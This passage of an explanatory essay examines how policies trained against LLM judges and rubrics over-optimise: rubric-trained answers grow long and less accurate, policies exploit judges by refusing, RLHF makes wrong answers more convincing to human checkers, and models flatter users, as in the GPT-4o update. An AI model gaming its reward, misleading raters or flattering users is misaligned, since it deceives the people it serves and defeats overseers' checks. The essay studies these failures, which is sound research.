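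Under the weak judge, the gap came closest to zero partway through training and then levelled off or widened, while the training judge's score kept rising. In all four main runs, that turning point was within 100 steps of the panel's peak. Across the three policy sizes, stopping there lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score on a 100-point scale, while stopping at the training judge's highest score lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points. The gap was a good signal for when to stop, but ignoring it did little harm in these runs.

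The gap can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because it is measured against an answer written to satisfy that rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, which a developer would take as a reason to continue.

### What the rubrics left out

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel models compare the final medical policy from the strong-judge run with the untrained one. With the rubric, they chose the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without it, they chose the untrained policy on 78.4%. The table gives the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

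| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of the first kind of criteria that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. It is easy to list what an answer about stale bread should mention, but impossible to list every false or irrelevant thing it might add.

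When different checkpoints answered the same prompt, the answers that met more of the content criteria made more claims, including more false ones, but the proportion of false claims was no higher. Length alone may therefore explain much of the lost correctness. These are correlations, and training on rubrics that give errors more weight could test the explanation.

The judges without a rubric weren't neutral either. They had instructions to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer the policy had learned to write. Milder instructions might have produced a smaller margin.

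A stronger training judge limited the damage. In ratings made without a rubric, overall quality in medicine fell by 0.95 points under the strong judge and 2.26 under the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65 points, respectively. Even with the strong judge, the trained science policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version.

These ratings conflict with the same medical policy's HealthBench score, which rose by about 10 points. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but about three-quarters of their weight also rewards content for being present. When the panel rated the policy's answers to HealthBench prompts without a rubric, the rating fell slightly after training, from 4.64 to 4.41. A higher HealthBench score is therefore weak evidence that rubric training improved answers overall, as are the gains that Gunjal and colleagues reported.

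### What remains untested

The two main studies got different results with gpt-oss-120b. Liu and colleagues' policies fooled it completely, while the policies that Mahmoud and colleagues trained directly against it did not exploit it increasingly often. One likely reason is that Mahmoud and colleagues asked it yes-or-no questions about specific content. A refusal contains almost none of that content, however well argued.

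Another possible reason is the length of training. In Liu and colleagues' runs, the scores jumped after 700 to 1,000 steps, whereas the 7-billion-parameter runs with rubrics ended at around 475. Steps in the two experiments are not the same size, so this comparison is rough. Liu and colleagues' test of rubrics doesn't resolve this, because their judge read the rubric but gave a single overall score, without reasoning. A longer run against gpt-oss-120b, with separate verdicts on each criterion, would help distinguish the two explanations.

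Neither study includes a large human evaluation of the trained policies. Liu and colleagues discovered refusals by reading outputs, but this doesn't show whether the policies improved before learning the exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues had experts check the graders, but not compare the trained policy with the untrained one. If doctors shared the panel's 78% preference for the untrained policy, about 50 blind comparisons would almost certainly show it. Neither study trained a policy against a leading commercial model or several judges at once, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once.

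### Rubrics that separate good answers from better ones

A rubric can also be better or worse written. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that it should be most accurate about the best answers. They assume that an answer's quality is its percentile among the starting policy's answers, from 0 to 1, and that the judge's scores are spread evenly over the same range. Let $q(u)$ be the quality of the answer that the judge scores $u$. After ideal training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, average quality is

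$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponential gives 63% of the weight to the top tenth of scores and less than 1% to the bottom half. Average quality is therefore 0.90 both with a perfect judge and with one that reverses the order of the bottom half. But if the judge moves the worst tenth of answers to the top and leaves the rest in order, average quality drops to 0.37. The KL divergence is 1.3 nats in all three cases, so measuring it would not reveal the drop.

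Some errors at the top are less harmful. A judge that only reverses the order within the best tenth of answers still gives 0.89, because all of those answers are good. The large losses come from bad answers that get top scores, as in the example where one sample in 1,000 contains a worthless answer.

To improve accuracy among the best answers, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a rubric and then refine it. In each round, GPT-4.1 compared the two answers that scored highest under the current rubric and revised the criteria to reflect how they differed. The answers came from models stronger than the policy. The table shows the results on medical questions for an 8-billion-parameter policy, with GPT-4.1 choosing between its answers and those of a fixed comparison model.

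| Training signal | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 17.2 |
| Imitating a stronger model's answers | 25.8% | 30.0 |
| Reward model, comparisons of the policy's own answers | 26.8% | 30.4 |
| Reward model, with a stronger model's answers added | 30.7% | 30.3 |
| Initial rubric | 21.7% | 30.0 |
| Rubric refined on four varied pairs | 34.4% | 35.1 |

The initial rubric did no better than imitation, so the gain came from refining it. Refinement also delayed over-optimisation. Policies trained on the initial rubric peaked early and declined quickly, while those trained on the refined one declined only late in the run. The refined rubric was still far from reliable at comparing good answers. Its ranking matched GPT-4.1's preference on 47.9% of such pairs, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as errors.

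GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners, so the win rates partly measure how well a policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences. HealthBench is a more independent check, but it shares the rubrics' emphasis on content. The comparison with reward models is uneven because the rubric runs used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, while the reward model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on a few thousand comparisons. Zhang and colleagues note that other developers have trained good reward models on up to 20 million comparisons. Their results are better evidence that rubrics use scarce data well than that rubrics beat reward models in general.

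What a rubric is based on also matters. Gupta and Joshi cite a HealthBench score of 35.9 for a policy trained on rubrics written with the help of reference answers, and 32.0 for one trained on rubrics written without them. In another experiment they cite, incomplete rubrics lowered results only gradually, while reversed criteria cut a score from 23.4 to 2.9. Omissions may therefore do limited harm, at least on tests that reward the same kind of content.

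Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, changed how training used the rubrics without rewriting them. At each step they removed a random part of each rubric, so that the policy was not rewarded for the same criterion every time. All the answers to a prompt were scored on the same remaining criteria, which kept the comparison within a GRPO group fair. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the reference judge.

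Without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter policy's reference score on science questions peaked at 67.5 near step 200 and fell to about 46 by step 600. With dropout, which removed half the criteria at each step, it peaked at 69.8 and fell to about 53. Over the last 200 steps, dropout raised the average reference score by 7 points in science and 2 in medicine. This helps a developer who can't tell when to stop, but stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a better policy than training with dropout to the end.

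*RubricArmor* (2026) objects that such methods leave the rubric's defects in place, and proposes fixing them before training starts. A developer could combine the two approaches by repairing the rubric first and then varying which criteria count at each step.

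## Whether human approval is itself only a proxy for quality

In the prompt-writing experiment, the judge's scores rose while human ratings barely changed, so the judge failed to predict how people would rate the new answers. If a developer built a judge that predicted human ratings perfectly, even for answers unlike any in its training data, optimising its score would reliably raise human approval. But it would improve the answers only if people give better answers higher ratings.

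An invented example shows how approval can fail as a proxy for quality. Half of a policy's answers are correct, and raters approve of them 80% of the time. Another 45% are wrong in ways that raters often notice, and raters approve of these 40% of the time. The last 5% are wrong but very persuasive, and raters approve of them 90% of the time. The judge's score equals the approval rate. The table shows the best policy under the usual objective with a KL penalty.

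| Penalty strength β | Average approval | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 78% |
| 0.02 | 89% | 6% |

Moderate optimisation helps a lot, because raters are right more often than not. Stronger optimisation shifts nearly all the probability to wrong answers that raters find persuasive. This over-optimisation occurs even though the judge predicts the raters' verdicts perfectly.

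### Three standards for an answer

Preference data usually record something close to a rater's quick judgment, which may differ from the rater's informed judgment and from what the user needs. Suppose a rater compares two explanations of why bread goes stale in the fridge. With thirty seconds, the rater might choose the one that says cold air dries the bread out, because it is confident and sounds familiar. With ten minutes and a food-science textbook, the same rater would choose the one about starch. The person who asked may only want soft bread, and a one-line suggestion to use the freezer might serve them best.

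Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, draw a similar distinction between three rewards. The first is what the developer wants, such as correctness, which experts without a time limit can usually establish. The second is the rating a person gives under time pressure. The third is the trained proxy that imitates those ratings. A learned judge that imitated the ratings perfectly would close the gap between the second and third rewards, but not between the first and second.

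### Are preferences the standard?

One response is that there is no gap between human approval and quality, because AI systems should satisfy people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call views of this kind preferentist. People who hold them accept some or all of four claims: people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, rational agents maximise expected utility, an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and a system serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

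The view has real attractions. It underlies much of economics, and it spares developers from deciding what is good for other people. It also has a formal argument behind it, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person and the AI system obey the axioms of expected utility and share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers any option that everyone prefers. If $U_i$ is person $i$'s utility function and $w_i$ is a fixed weight, the system's own utility function must then be a weighted sum:

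$$U_{\text{system}} = \sum_i w_i \, U_i$$

Using a different standard requires rejecting one of these assumptions, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the first. They argue that people can have no preference between two options without finding them equally good, as when someone must choose between a democracy where they risk poverty and a prosperous country without political freedom. Expected utility theory also doesn't explain which preferences are worth satisfying. People have reasons for their preferences, but a recorded choice leaves those reasons out. If a rater picks the cold-air answer because they mistakenly think it is true, satisfying that choice frustrates their wish for a true answer.

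Their other argument is that developers normally ask annotators how well an answer follows the instructions, or whether it is helpful, harmless and truthful, rather than whether they personally like it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the replies "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements. Such a judgement is evidence of whether an answer meets a standard, and the rater can get it wrong. This seems to me the stronger argument for learned judges, because it doesn't depend on any theory of rationality. A developer who asks for truthful answers has already accepted that a rater who approves a false one has made a mistake.

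A preferentist can reply that only informed preferences count, meaning those people would have with enough facts and time to think. This handles the cold-air answer, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept it as a partial solution. It works less well when preferences change without becoming better informed, as when people adapt to an addictive product. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that checking whether a system satisfies expressed preferences doesn't show whether it respects people or shapes what they want. A model that gradually accustoms its users to praise would earn more of their approval without serving them better.

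Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align a general-purpose assistant with the ideal of a good assistant, as negotiated by the people it affects. This negotiation may itself depend on people's preferences. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) also proposes that AI systems follow terms people could agree on. It assumes that agreement aims at mutual benefit, and it defines benefit by preferences or welfare.

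Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object to the negotiation itself, since people with harmful values could agree on a harmful standard. They want AI systems to pursue competence within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They also don't think developers can simply replace approval with results. A system rewarded for patients' health could learn to lie to them, since exaggerating how well a treatment works may persuade them to keep taking it. They therefore treat honesty as a limit instead of one goal among several.

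These disagreements matter less when an answer is persuasive but wrong. A preferentist who counts only informed preferences, a defender of the good-assistant ideal, and Kazeev and Phan would all say that a convincing falsehood is a bad answer. They could still disagree about praise that a user enjoys while knowing that the model praises everyone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks, such as help with maths homework, where people can easily say how much they value correctness relative to brevity.

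### Training that made errors more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested whether optimising a model for human approval makes people worse at spotting its errors. They used PPO to train one 7-billion-parameter policy to answer two-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They then compared each policy with its starting version on 250 questions per task.

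For the reading task, 35 people hired through a freelancing site had the passage and three minutes to check each answer. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of answers that people accepted on questions that both versions of the policy got wrong.

| Task | Source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after |
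|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Judge trained on ratings for this task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Judge trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

True accuracy hardly changed in any of the three settings. After training with the first judge, people misjudged 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the policy was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, so they weren't trying less hard.

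Of the three rewards, the programming reward comes closest to predicting raters perfectly, although it isn't a learned judge. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues noticed that people checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward correlated at 0.59 with people's verdicts, compared with 0.63 between one person and another, so it predicted a rater almost as well as a second rater could. Training on it still made wrong programs more convincing. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the policy's errors misled people far less often.

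Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the reading experiment. The judges received the question, the options and the policy's argument, but never the passage, so they had no way to reward the policy for being right. The policy could hardly have learned to be right either, because it received only about 482 tokens of the passage. By GPT-4o's estimate, that was too little to determine the answer in 86–88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy learned to pick the same letter about 98% of the time.

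They then reran the setting with the Chatbot Arena judge, giving both models the full passages and using a newer policy that could reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer policy and the shortened inputs, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text accounts for much of the difference. However, accuracy no longer fell during training even with the shortened inputs, so the original result also depended on other details.

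Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of it posted on the forum LessWrong. They said that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the judge to imitate raters who have no time to read it. Withholding the passage is a reasonable way to model weak supervision, but their paper presented the result as a consequence of standard RLHF. A developer who wanted correct answers would not normally hide the text that the questions are about.

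The human results are harder to dismiss, because people who did have the passage accepted more wrong answers after training, however artificial that training was. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming policy, although they found that the setup also cut off about a third of the programming prompts. They don't dispute that optimising for approval can reward misleading people. The experiment is good evidence that people can be misled in this way, but weak evidence about how often ordinary training misleads them. The reading task went wrong partly because the judges lacked the passage, and the programming task mainly because of what Wen and colleagues asked of the raters, who had ten minutes and usually wrote only a few tests.

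### How strongly people prefer agreement

A policy can also gain approval by agreeing with the user's mistakes, a form of sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 common misconceptions and paired a flattering answer that argued for the user's mistaken belief with a correction. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the flattering answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the flattering answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

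The 95% figure overstates the preference for flattery, because a correction without an explanation is also a less informative answer. The flattering answers were also unusually persuasive, because Sharma and colleagues had a model write 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that another reward model scored highest. Five crowd workers judged each pair of answers. They mostly preferred corrections that included an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers had no internet access and did not hold the misconceptions themselves. Users who do hold them might be less willing to choose a correction.

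Sharma and colleagues also added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation that the reward model scored, and the same model then selected fewer flattering answers. Some of the problem therefore came from what the reward model was asked to score. But a clearer question wouldn't give crowd workers the knowledge to recognise a hard misconception, so more ratings of the same kind probably wouldn't fix the rest.

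The wider claim that human feedback teaches flattery has since weakened. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, an October 2026 study at Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues used an LLM judge to measure how much the answers in three human preference datasets validated the user. They then calculated how much more often people preferred the more validating answer than the less validating one. The table gives these differences in percentage points.

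| Dataset | Who chose the answers | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors asking their own questions | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Using the first of these datasets, Sharma and colleagues had found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. The new figures suggest that much of this preference is appropriate, because it is right to agree with a valid claim. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters strongly favoured validation of invalid moral claims. Community Alignment's annotators slightly disfavoured it. The three groups had different prompts and answers as well as different instructions, so this comparison can't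 show how much the instructions mattered.

Even a weak preference in the data can have a large effect after optimisation. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more validating in 35.5% of pairs and less validating in 24.9%. If a reward model attributed this difference entirely to validation, it would score the more validating answer higher by $\ln(35.5/24.9)$, or about 0.35 points. With β at 0.1, the best policy would multiply the odds of that answer by about 35. This is an upper estimate, since validating answers may also be better in other ways, and a good reward model would base its scores on those qualities instead. But a reward model that learned to reward agreement with valid claims could also reward agreement with invalid ones.

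Bhattacharjee and colleagues also produced some inappropriate agreement without human raters. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with an LLM judge whose rubric emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, the policy agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than policies trained on rubrics that played those values down. The effect is modest, especially since they had picked values likely to produce it, but it clearly came from the judge's instructions.

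Satisfaction can also diverge from quality without flattery. In an experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to over 80%. On a test called Marketplace, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI gave its fullest explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

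The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the user feedback probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and the company gave no results from training with and without the new reward, so we don't know how much of the problem that reward caused.

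The update then did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In a trial, a small group of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor check on this reward because it relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that had learned to please people in the moment would do well on those measures. The same problem arises when a reference judge shares the training judge's flaws. The expert testers did notice something wrong, and their assessments were closer to the considered judgement a rater might make with more time.

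I mostly fault how OpenAI used its users' ratings. The users weren't necessarily mistaken about what they liked, but a thumbs-up records a reaction to one answer, and OpenAI gave it too much weight as a measure of whether the model was good for people. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that users come to regret, but it would still miss harm that they never notice. Neither account suggests that a judge had mispredicted the ratings.

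### The creature metaphors

The second case was a much less harmful habit. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1's release. In *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026), OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for one of ChatGPT's optional personalities.

ChatGPT's Nerdy personality was meant to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same tasks without these words.

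That percentage measures how widespread the tendency was, not how large. The comparison also doesn't show that the words caused the higher reward, since answers that mentioned goblins may have been more playful in other ways. This distinction hardly matters for training, because a policy also learns features that merely accompany highly rewarded answers.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of creatures grew by nearly the same proportion without them. The company also found many creature words in the example answers used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. It suggests a loop in which a model learns the habit of mentioning creatures from the reward, writes answers that contain it, and spreads it further when developers train on those answers.

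In this case, the fault lay in the judge or its instructions. OpenAI doesn't say what kind of judge produced the reward and mentions no human raters, so we have no basis for blaming human preferences. A goblin metaphor may have been a fair example of the playful style the company asked for. The reward caused problems because it favoured the same few words across many tasks, and because training spread those words to answers where nobody had asked for playfulness.

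People noticed this habit before OpenAI understood it. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and employees kept reporting goblins in later models. In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then it had already started training GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had that personality.

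## What optimised answers do to benchmarks scored by judges

An LLM judge grades the answers on many open-ended benchmarks, including MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. If the same judge supplied the reward during a model's training, a higher grade can't show that the model's answers improved, because training raises that judge's scores whether or not they did.

A different judge helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Suppose training raises average quality by $\Delta Q$ and the training judge's average error by $\Delta E$. If both judges' errors are random, equally large and have a correlation of $\rho$, the second judge will on average report a gain of

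$$\Delta Q + \rho \, \Delta E$$

Suppose optimisation raises the training judge's score by 2 points, 1 from better quality and 1 from the judge's errors. The measured gain would be 1, the true gain, under a second judge with unrelated errors, and 2 under a judge with the same errors. The developer sees only the total, so a measured gain of 1.5 could come entirely from quality or partly from error.

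Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, simulated optimising for a judge with search systems from TREC 2024, part of a long-running series of evaluations. An LLM judge called UMBRELA graded how relevant each system's results were, and people graded the results for 27 queries. Among the top 60 systems, UMBRELA's grades and the human grades ranked 8% of pairs in opposite orders. Clarke and Dietz then re-sorted every system's results by UMBRELA's grades and scored the systems again. The share of pairs ranked in opposite orders rose to 18%, and among the top five systems it was seven of the ten pairs. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with people.

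Re-sorting with UMBRELA improved the systems' human grades. But once every system used UMBRELA, its grades were a much poorer guide to which system was better.

### Gaming, side effects and selection

A model can rank higher than it deserves because someone games the judge, because its training data came from a similar judge, or because its developer entered many versions and published the best.

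Clarke's team entered a system at TREC that was designed to exploit the automatic grades. It ranked fifth by UMBRELA's grades and 28th by the human ones. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* showed in 2024 that a model giving the same irrelevant answer to every question could reach top-ranked scores on judge-scored benchmarks.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) points out that a system can pick up a judge's preferences by accident, for example through its training data. Li, Sun and colleagues measured this in *Preference Leakage* (2025) by fine-tuning small "student" models on 30,000 answers from a "teacher" model, which was GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3. They then compared pairs of students, using each student's teacher as the judge in turn. Their leakage score measures how much better the students do when their own teachers judge. A score of 24% could mean that each student wins 62%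 of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher does.

The score was 23.6% for students of GPT-4o and Gemini built on the same 7-billion-parameter model, and close to zero for students of GPT-4o and Llama. It was 8.9% when the judges were other models from the teachers' series. When students learned from their teachers' verdicts through DPO instead of imitating their answers, the score was 5.2%, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons instead of 47%. DPO is the closest of these cases to training on a judge's scores, so such training may have only a modest side effect, though reinforcement learning can optimise much harder for a judge's preferences.

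The teachers recognised their own students' answers at about the rate expected by chance, but a small classifier could tell the students apart 82% of the time. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut one leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Style therefore seems to account for much of the preference. No people rated the answers in the main experiment, so it shows that the judges disagreed and favoured their own students, but not which judge was right.

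Picking the version of a model that scores highest inflates its benchmark score, even if the developer never trains on the judge. If ten equally good versions each receive a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. With 27 versions, the average excess is about 20 points. This is best-of-n applied to whole models, and it inflates scores from any noisy grader, including a crowd of human voters.

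### How often judges make the same mistakes

Using several judges can protect a benchmark from optimised answers, but how much depends on how far the judges' errors overlap. Suppose three judges each wrongly accept 10% of bad answers. If their errors are independent, all three accept only $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, of bad answers. If their errors coincide completely, that figure is 10%, the same as for one judge.

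Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would probably agree more than 33% of the time. But agreement was higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, the resulting scores were too high for weaker models, especially those from the same company, and too low for stronger ones.

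Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied judges choosing between two answers. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel provides about as much evidence as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Ten judges based on small open-weight models had an average correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent ones. A panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was far more accurate, at 91–93% per judge, but its correlation was 0.56. Those three judges were worth only 1.4, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

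If the three judges that each accept 10% of bad answers had that correlation, any two would both accept $0.1^2 + 0.56 \times 0.1 \times 0.9$, or 6.0%, of bad answers. All three would accept between 2.1% and 6.0%, which is 20 to 60 times the rate for independent judges. The judges that Mahmoud and colleagues used to check rubric training also came from three companies, so their unanimous verdicts may be weaker evidence than they seem.

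Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the benchmark. If 3% of its labels were wrong, good judges would all appear to err on those pairs. If each judge had an 8% error rate, those labels alone would make two judges err together about five times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation hardly changed when they adjusted for difficulty. But they measured difficulty by how weaker judges did, which wouldn't reliably identify wrong labels, so their experiment doesn't show what causes the correlation.

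Adding five weaker, open-weight judges to six frontier ones made the panel's errors more independent, raising its worth from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, so a more independent panel can be less accurate. Even a different kind of system may make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model.

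Judges also tend to favour their own answers and those of models in the same family. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer contains commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly mark the criterion as met if the answer was their own. On HealthBench, where the criteria are more subjective, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote across five model families reduced the bias on the checkable criteria but didn't eliminate it.

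Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most measured self-preference comes from the judge's uncertainty rather than favouritism. A judge that couldn't answer a question correctly may also struggle to recognise a correct answer to it, whoever wrote the alternative. To test this, they replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference in earlier experiments, and only about half of those results remained statistically significant.

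This matters for rankings, because a judge that is equally lenient towards every model's wrong answers gives its own family no special advantage. Equal leniency is less reassuring to a developer who wants to know whether training improved a policy, because the policy can still learn to benefit from it.

Judges still seem to show some favouritism towards their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had judges from four open-weight families compare answers from all four. Each family received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three. The advantage persisted after controlling for the verdicts of human raters who didn't know which models had written the answers. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token by token, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%, so familiar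 style may explain much of the preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), judges graded selections instead of generated text, which left little style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared under blind evaluation but returned when a selection was labelled as the judge's own, even falsely.

### Correcting for length and style

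If developers know which surface feature a judge overrates, they can try to subtract its effect. AlpacaEval has GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that just asking one GPT-4 model for detailed answers instead of concise ones raised its win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%.

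Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(\text{model strength} + \phi \cdot \text{length difference} + \text{instruction difficulty}\right)$$

Setting the length difference to zero then gives the model's predicted win rate if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Suppose a model's strength contributes −0.4 for a typical instruction and its longer answers contribute 0.6. Its raw win rate is $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%, but its corrected win rate is $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40%. After this correction, the GPT-4 model's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% when it was asked for concise or detailed answers.

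The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, but the comparison covered only 38 models and the improvement was not quite statistically significant. The higher correlation doesn't show that the corrected score measures quality, because human voters favour longer answers too. The judge may simply have favoured them more than the voters did.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied the same idea to Chatbot Arena votes. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, while the coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were all about 0.03 or less. Between two equally strong models, the one with a length advantage of one standard deviation would win about 56% of votes. Controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

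Longer answers may also be more complete, and the regression can't separate that benefit from padding. It also needs both short and long answers from each model. If a model always writes at length, the data contain little information about how it would do with shorter answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether each model's answers include both.

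The more basic limit is that a regression corrects only for features that someone has listed. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, later added emojis and emotional tone to the Arena's list. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, then examined about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government arena. They found that an increase of one standard deviation in vocabulary variety, which was on neither list, went with 16.8% higher odds of winning, compared with 11.0% for bold text. Their full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but comparisons with other benchmarks didn't show that the adjusted ranking measured capability better.

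Optimisation makes this limit more serious, because a policy can find features that nobody would think to list. For example, counting headings or words would not have revealed that the policy Liu and colleagues trained got its high score on Arena-Hard by refusing requests.

### Rankings by human votes

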